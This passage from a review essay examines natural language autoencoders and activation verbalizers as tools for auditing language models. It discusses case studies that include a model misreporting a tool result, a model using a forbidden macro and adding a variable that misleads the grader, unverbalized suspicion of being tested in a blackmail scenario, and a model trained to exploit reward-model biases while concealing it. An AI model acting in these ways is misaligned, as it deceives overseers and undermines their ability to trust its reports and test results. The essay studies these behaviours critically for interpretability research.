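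Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma because a linear map may miss variables that the network stores in a more complex format, while an unrestricted map can find any variable in any network. They recommend choosing the map case by case, and using linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear storage. Researchers had already debated whether probes should be simple or powerful, and the same question arises here for interventions.

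The steering experiments are less exposed to this problem because nobody trained the maps on the answers the interventions were meant to produce. The NLA's reconstructor learned only to rebuild activations, and Gong and colleagues didn't fit their replacements to the model's answers. But the reconstructor is a truncated copy of the target model, so it has considerable capacity of its own. Given text saying that even numbers bring a penalty, it may infer that odd numbers are better and encode that conclusion in the rebuilt activation. The vector would then contain the answer, as it may have with the mouse. Researchers could check this by training a probe on the target model's activations to predict whether its answer will be odd or even, then applying the probe to the vector before adding it.

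## Use in audits and on reasoning the model does not write out

In most of the tests so far, the researchers knew the right answer, such as a secret word or the text the target model had read. Safety auditors usually have no known answer to check against when they want to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested or what it assumes about its user. They have to compare the readout with other evidence, which often supports a narrower claim than the one in the readout.

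### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used a verbalizer to investigate odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026. The model's system card, a safety report, calls this verbalizer an activation oracle. Unlike Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, it received no question and generated 256 tokens of free text about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later presented the same investigations as case studies of NLAs.

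Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. One message, from someone drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room, got a reply in Russian. The verbalizer mentioned Russian at the word "next", and at "sitting" it described broken English that was probably translated from Russian. Both words come before "vodka", and the model computes each activation only from the text up to that point, so neither activation could depend on that word.

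The researchers checked this finding in several ways:

| Check | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Read the same activations with a sparse autoencoder | A latent linked to "Russia" and "Moscow" became active at "next" | The activation carried information related to Russia |
| Replace "vodka" with "champagne" | The model still replied in Russian | The behaviour didn't depend on that word |
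| Count the languages named in readouts from five transcripts | The language of the eventual reply appeared long before the reply, and others stayed near zero | The verbalizer wasn't naming languages at random |
| Search the training data | Some English translations of foreign prompts had replies in the original language | The behaviour had a plausible cause |

The sparse autoencoder provides the best evidence that the verbalizer read the association with Russian from the target model's activation. The verbalizer began as an early version of Opus 4.6, so it may have learned from the same faulty data to associate such messages with Russian. It could then have recovered the English words and added the association itself. A sparse autoencoder latent that became active at the same word makes this less likely, because the latent responds to a direction in the target model's activation and can't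 draw on a language model's knowledge.

All five transcripts ended in a language switch. Messages that the model answered in English would be a useful comparison, since the readouts might mention foreign languages there too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data because the readouts named a language before the message gave any plausible clue to it. They found such data, so the readouts led to a productive hypothesis. To show that the data caused the language switching, they would have to train a model without that data. Even that wouldn't establish that the model assumed its user spoke Russian, because training on English prompts with Russian replies could teach a model to switch languages without any assumption about the user.

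*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test where the researchers do know the user's first language. It measures whether an NLA can recover that language from English essays by native speakers of nine languages. A language model that reads the essay would be an important baseline, because the writer's English may contain enough clues to identify it.

### A tool that returned the wrong number

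In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to run code for a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the readouts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result.

They compared this account with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to later features and to the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. This feature contributed more to the model's written answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result. The graph supports the account that the model calculated the answer early and that this calculation affected its reply. Šekrst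 and Geld add that an attribution graph is only a hypothesis until someone changes the features and sees the predicted effect. Here, the test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the model reports 492.

The system card gives a slightly different history. Features related to deception first made Anthropic suspect that the model meant to mislead the user, and the attribution graph then revealed the more innocent explanation. Anthropic cites the verbalizer only for the separate claim that the model associated its answer with deception after writing it. The readouts and the graph agree about the early calculation, but the researchers may not have predicted this from the readouts and then tested it.

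The evidence about deception is weaker. After "491", the verbalizer described an assistant giving "a subtly wrong answer". But 491 was the right answer to the problem and was wrong only as a report of the tool's output. Features related to deception became active at the same point, so the verbalizer probably didn't invent the theme. Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, and it wrote doubts such as "hmm, are you sure?" But the model had the whole transcript when it wrote those messages and may have detected the mismatch only then.

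Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found mentions of deception only at the misreported answer. They conclude that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The lack of earlier mentions is weak evidence against a plan, because verbalizers often omit information that an activation contains.

Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's own output contained no such reasoning. However, anyone who read the instructions and the script could reach the same conclusion, and a verbalizer that recovered their content could produce the same description. The readout therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only the text.

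### Unspoken suspicion of a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Developers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, which misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

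Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 didn't express. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. In one transcript, it declined to do so and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

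To measure this systematically, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers also judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

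The researchers applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the measure flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website.

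The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so the higher rates on evaluations are more persuasive than those just above 5%, which don't clearly exceed the noise floor.

### Three attempts to change the suspicion

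Nobody can observe whether the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure rose and fell when it should. One check compared evaluations with ordinary use. They also included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards, since these can resemble alignment tests. The rate was low in these conversations too.

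Another check used steering. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. They added the difference to the model's activations at every layer, or subtracted it, and sampled new responses to six evaluations. On all six, including those where the model never mentioned a test, adding the difference raised the measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.

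For the remaining check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results support using the measure to compare evaluations or versions of a prompt. They don't show what a particular percentage means, partly because the percentage depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose each description has an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test. With 50 descriptions, 26% of transcripts would get at least one flag. For the same model, the figure would be 6% with 10 descriptions and 70% with 200.

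The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple search of the model's written output. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, so they often missed the relevant passage. But even descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for relative comparisons only.

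### Could the verbalizer be recognising the test?

A verbalizer that recovers the format of a prompt and recognises it as a test could produce the same pattern. The verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6, which can recognise many public benchmarks, and some of the verbalizer's descriptions named them, such as "GPQA-style question". Evaluation prompts look more like benchmarks than ordinary conversations do, and the realistic rewrites remove much of that resemblance. Steering adds information about testing to the activations, so the verbalizer could report it whether or not the activations encoded any suspicion of being tested before steering.

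Šekrst and Geld raise a related objection about the target model. They accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but object that it might represent only that the prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark. Such a state would respond to all three changes in the same way as a belief about being in a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less likely to add its own inference than a model that answers a follow-up question about the transcript, because its verbalizer receives one activation at a time, while the follow-up model can combine clues from the whole text. This is a reasonable advantage, but one activation may be enough for the verbalizer to identify a familiar format.

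A useful text baseline would be a language model that reads each transcript and estimates how much it looks like a test. Researchers could then check whether the NLA predicts the target model's behaviour better than this baseline does. They could also give the same text to two copies of the model, only one of which had learned about a benchmark in training. A faithful verbalizer should name the benchmark only for that copy.

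Donnelly and colleagues built a model that supplies the missing labels, at least in a simplified form. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. Further training removed most discussion of tests from the model's written reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers on a standard multiple-choice exam and 14.8% of answers in ordinary conversations. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tested.

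The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. They built their decoders for the original Qwen model, so the decoders contained no information about the symbol's meaning. The Jacobian Lens in the table converts an activation into scores for individual words, and the researchers combined these into a single score for testing. Each column gives the AUROC of the best version of one method.

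| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

None of the methods worked consistently, even though Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of several versions after seeing the results. The oracle's median score was 0.632. A copy of Qwen without the oracle training reached 0.580 when they chose its best version the same way, so learning to read activations added little.

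The reasoning problems also show how a prompt's format can be mistaken for awareness. Each prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

The symbol is an imperfect label because it tracked the model's recognition of exam-like questions but not its suspicions about why someone was making a request, which are closer to what the blackmail test might provoke. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test NLAs, but their design would let researchers check an NLA against individual prompts instead of only comparing averages.

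### The model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a motive that developers had trained into a model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study. Its developers first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper described 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The developers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

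The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It won if its report established that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, but not if it found only the chocolate bias.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's description of the response mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect the odd behaviours to one cause, and didn't help it find significantly more of them. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, the search worked well and the NLA gave no benefit.

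Two of the researchers' choices made success easier. They read a layer where an earlier study had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know to choose that layer. They also changed the grading rules from an earlier version of the game to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. This change particularly favours tools like NLAs.

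A more basic difficulty is that the verbalizer started from the audited model's weights. The NLA's training data contained nothing about the fictional paper, but the verbalizer had already learned about it from the documents. An activation might therefore carry only "chocolate in a recipe", and the verbalizer might supply the rest from its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the initial weights contained this knowledge, and they interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the audited model had learned.

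This interpretation is reasonable for the audit. The verbalizer could have learned about the fictional paper only from the audited model's training, so a description that names the paper is good evidence that the audited model had learned about it too. The description is much weaker evidence that the audited model was thinking about the paper when it wrote the recipe.

One result suggests that the mentions of reward models came from the activations. NLAs for a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. A verbalizer that could recall the paper from the chocolate alone should have been able to do so at that layer too. The earlier study also found no features for reward-model bias at later layers. Still, these NLAs were trained separately and may have differed in what they tended to write.

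The system card describes a similar case. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in the format of a well-known experiment on deceptive behaviour, which involved a fictional company called Jones Foods. The response didn't mention the company, but the verbalizer's output did, and it often mentioned December 2024, when the researchers published the experiment. Anthropic concludes that the model associated the prompt with the experiment. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had sometimes mentioned Jones Foods when given such prompts, and the verbalizer also began as an early version of Opus 4.6. The verbalizer may therefore have detected the format and supplied the company's name itself.

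The necessary controls resemble those in PersonaQA. Researchers could train a verbalizer from the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents, and use it on the audited model. They could also use the audited model's verbalizer on the original Haiku 3.5 and check whether its descriptions still mention reward-model biases.

Other researchers have tried the first of these controls on simpler secrets. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took verbalizers trained on four original models and applied them to copies that had learned the secret-word game. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the activations of copies that had learned the game, and had an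 NLA describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the copies.

But these secrets were ordinary words that the verbalizers had already learned. A verbalizer that had never been trained on text about the fictional Oxford paper might be unable to name it, as with PersonaQA's invented countries.

### Mathematics in a single forward pass

Language models can also do some reasoning in a *forward pass*, the single run through the layers that produces one token. This reasoning leaves no written record, so a verbalizer that could reveal it would be especially useful for monitoring. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, a post from June 2026, tests whether publicly available NLAs can do this and concludes "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

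The test uses about 900 problems from school mathematics competitions in the United States and Hungary. The target model gets ten examples and five copies of the problem, which slightly improves its performance, and then must answer immediately. An NLA describes the activation at the last position before the answer. Language models grade the description on whether it reveals the model's answer, its method, the values it calculated and any mistake it made.

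The researchers tested NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The Qwen NLA was nearly useless. The table covers the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each answered 45 of them correctly and 78 incorrectly.

| Description | Gemma right (%) | Gemma wrong (%) | Llama right (%) | Llama wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84 | 47 | 78 | 38 |
| Singles out that answer | 42 | 0 | 44 | 10 |
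| At least hints at steps that could lead to it | 76 | 14 | 60 | 21 |
| Resembles a chain of thought | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

One of the best descriptions came from a problem asking for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Descriptions this good were rare, and most descriptions also contained irrelevant methods and numbers.

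The difference between right and wrong answers is a warning sign that the verbalizer may be supplying its own content. A verbalizer that guesses the problem and solves it itself will usually describe steps towards the right answer, so its description will fit the target model's output only when the model was right. The difference may also arise because the models reason less coherently, or guess, when they fail. The descriptions aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

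### Invented steps that fit as well as real ones

The researchers also checked whether the reconstruction scores could show that the descriptions contained real intermediate steps. They used the average activation over all the problems as a baseline. The reconstructions from Qwen's NLA were further from the true activations than this average was. When the researchers varied only the price of a can of soup in one problem, all three NLAs did worse than the average activation for that problem.

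An NLA can score worse than a constant prediction and still carry some information, because a systematic error lowers its score every time. Gemma's reconstructed activations changed with the price of the soup, and Llama's changed slightly. But the reconstruction errors were larger than the differences in the activations caused by the price, so the scores can't confirm that a description contains details as fine as the numbers in a calculation.

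As another control, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the problem statements and ten example descriptions, and had it invent descriptions without access to any activations. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the NLA's own, but the best of ten was as good. Choosing the best of ten uses the activation, but adds at most 3.3 bits of information. The reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that the real descriptions reveal more than someone could guess from the problem.

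When an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B received the activations over a problem's text, it reliably wrote a convincing solution that ended in the right answer. It did so just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was apparently recovering the problem from the activations and solving it itself.

The most useful descriptions would explain a model's mistakes, since a verbalizer that solves the problem itself wouldn't reproduce them. Descriptions hinted at a relevant mistake for only 6% of Gemma's wrong answers and 3% of Llama's. Over the full set, only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers had a description that explained the answer with reasonable confidence.

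In one of these two cases, the problem asked for the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The right answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned a search for the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a certain test for primes, which is 561. When the researchers edited the mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6.

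The researchers' controls make even this case less convincing. Claude Opus easily guessed the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer. When the researchers had Gemma invent a description from the same information, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts. Steering was also less specific than it seemed. Across 65 promising problems, steering with a vector from the problem's own edited description corrected 11 answers, while using a vector from another problem corrected 10.

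The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which may do little reasoning in a single forward pass or settle on an answer only after the layer that the NLA reads. A better test would use problems where a causal experiment has identified a wrong intermediate value that affects the model's answer. A verbalizer that reads the activation could report that value, while one that solves the problem itself would tend to report the correct value.
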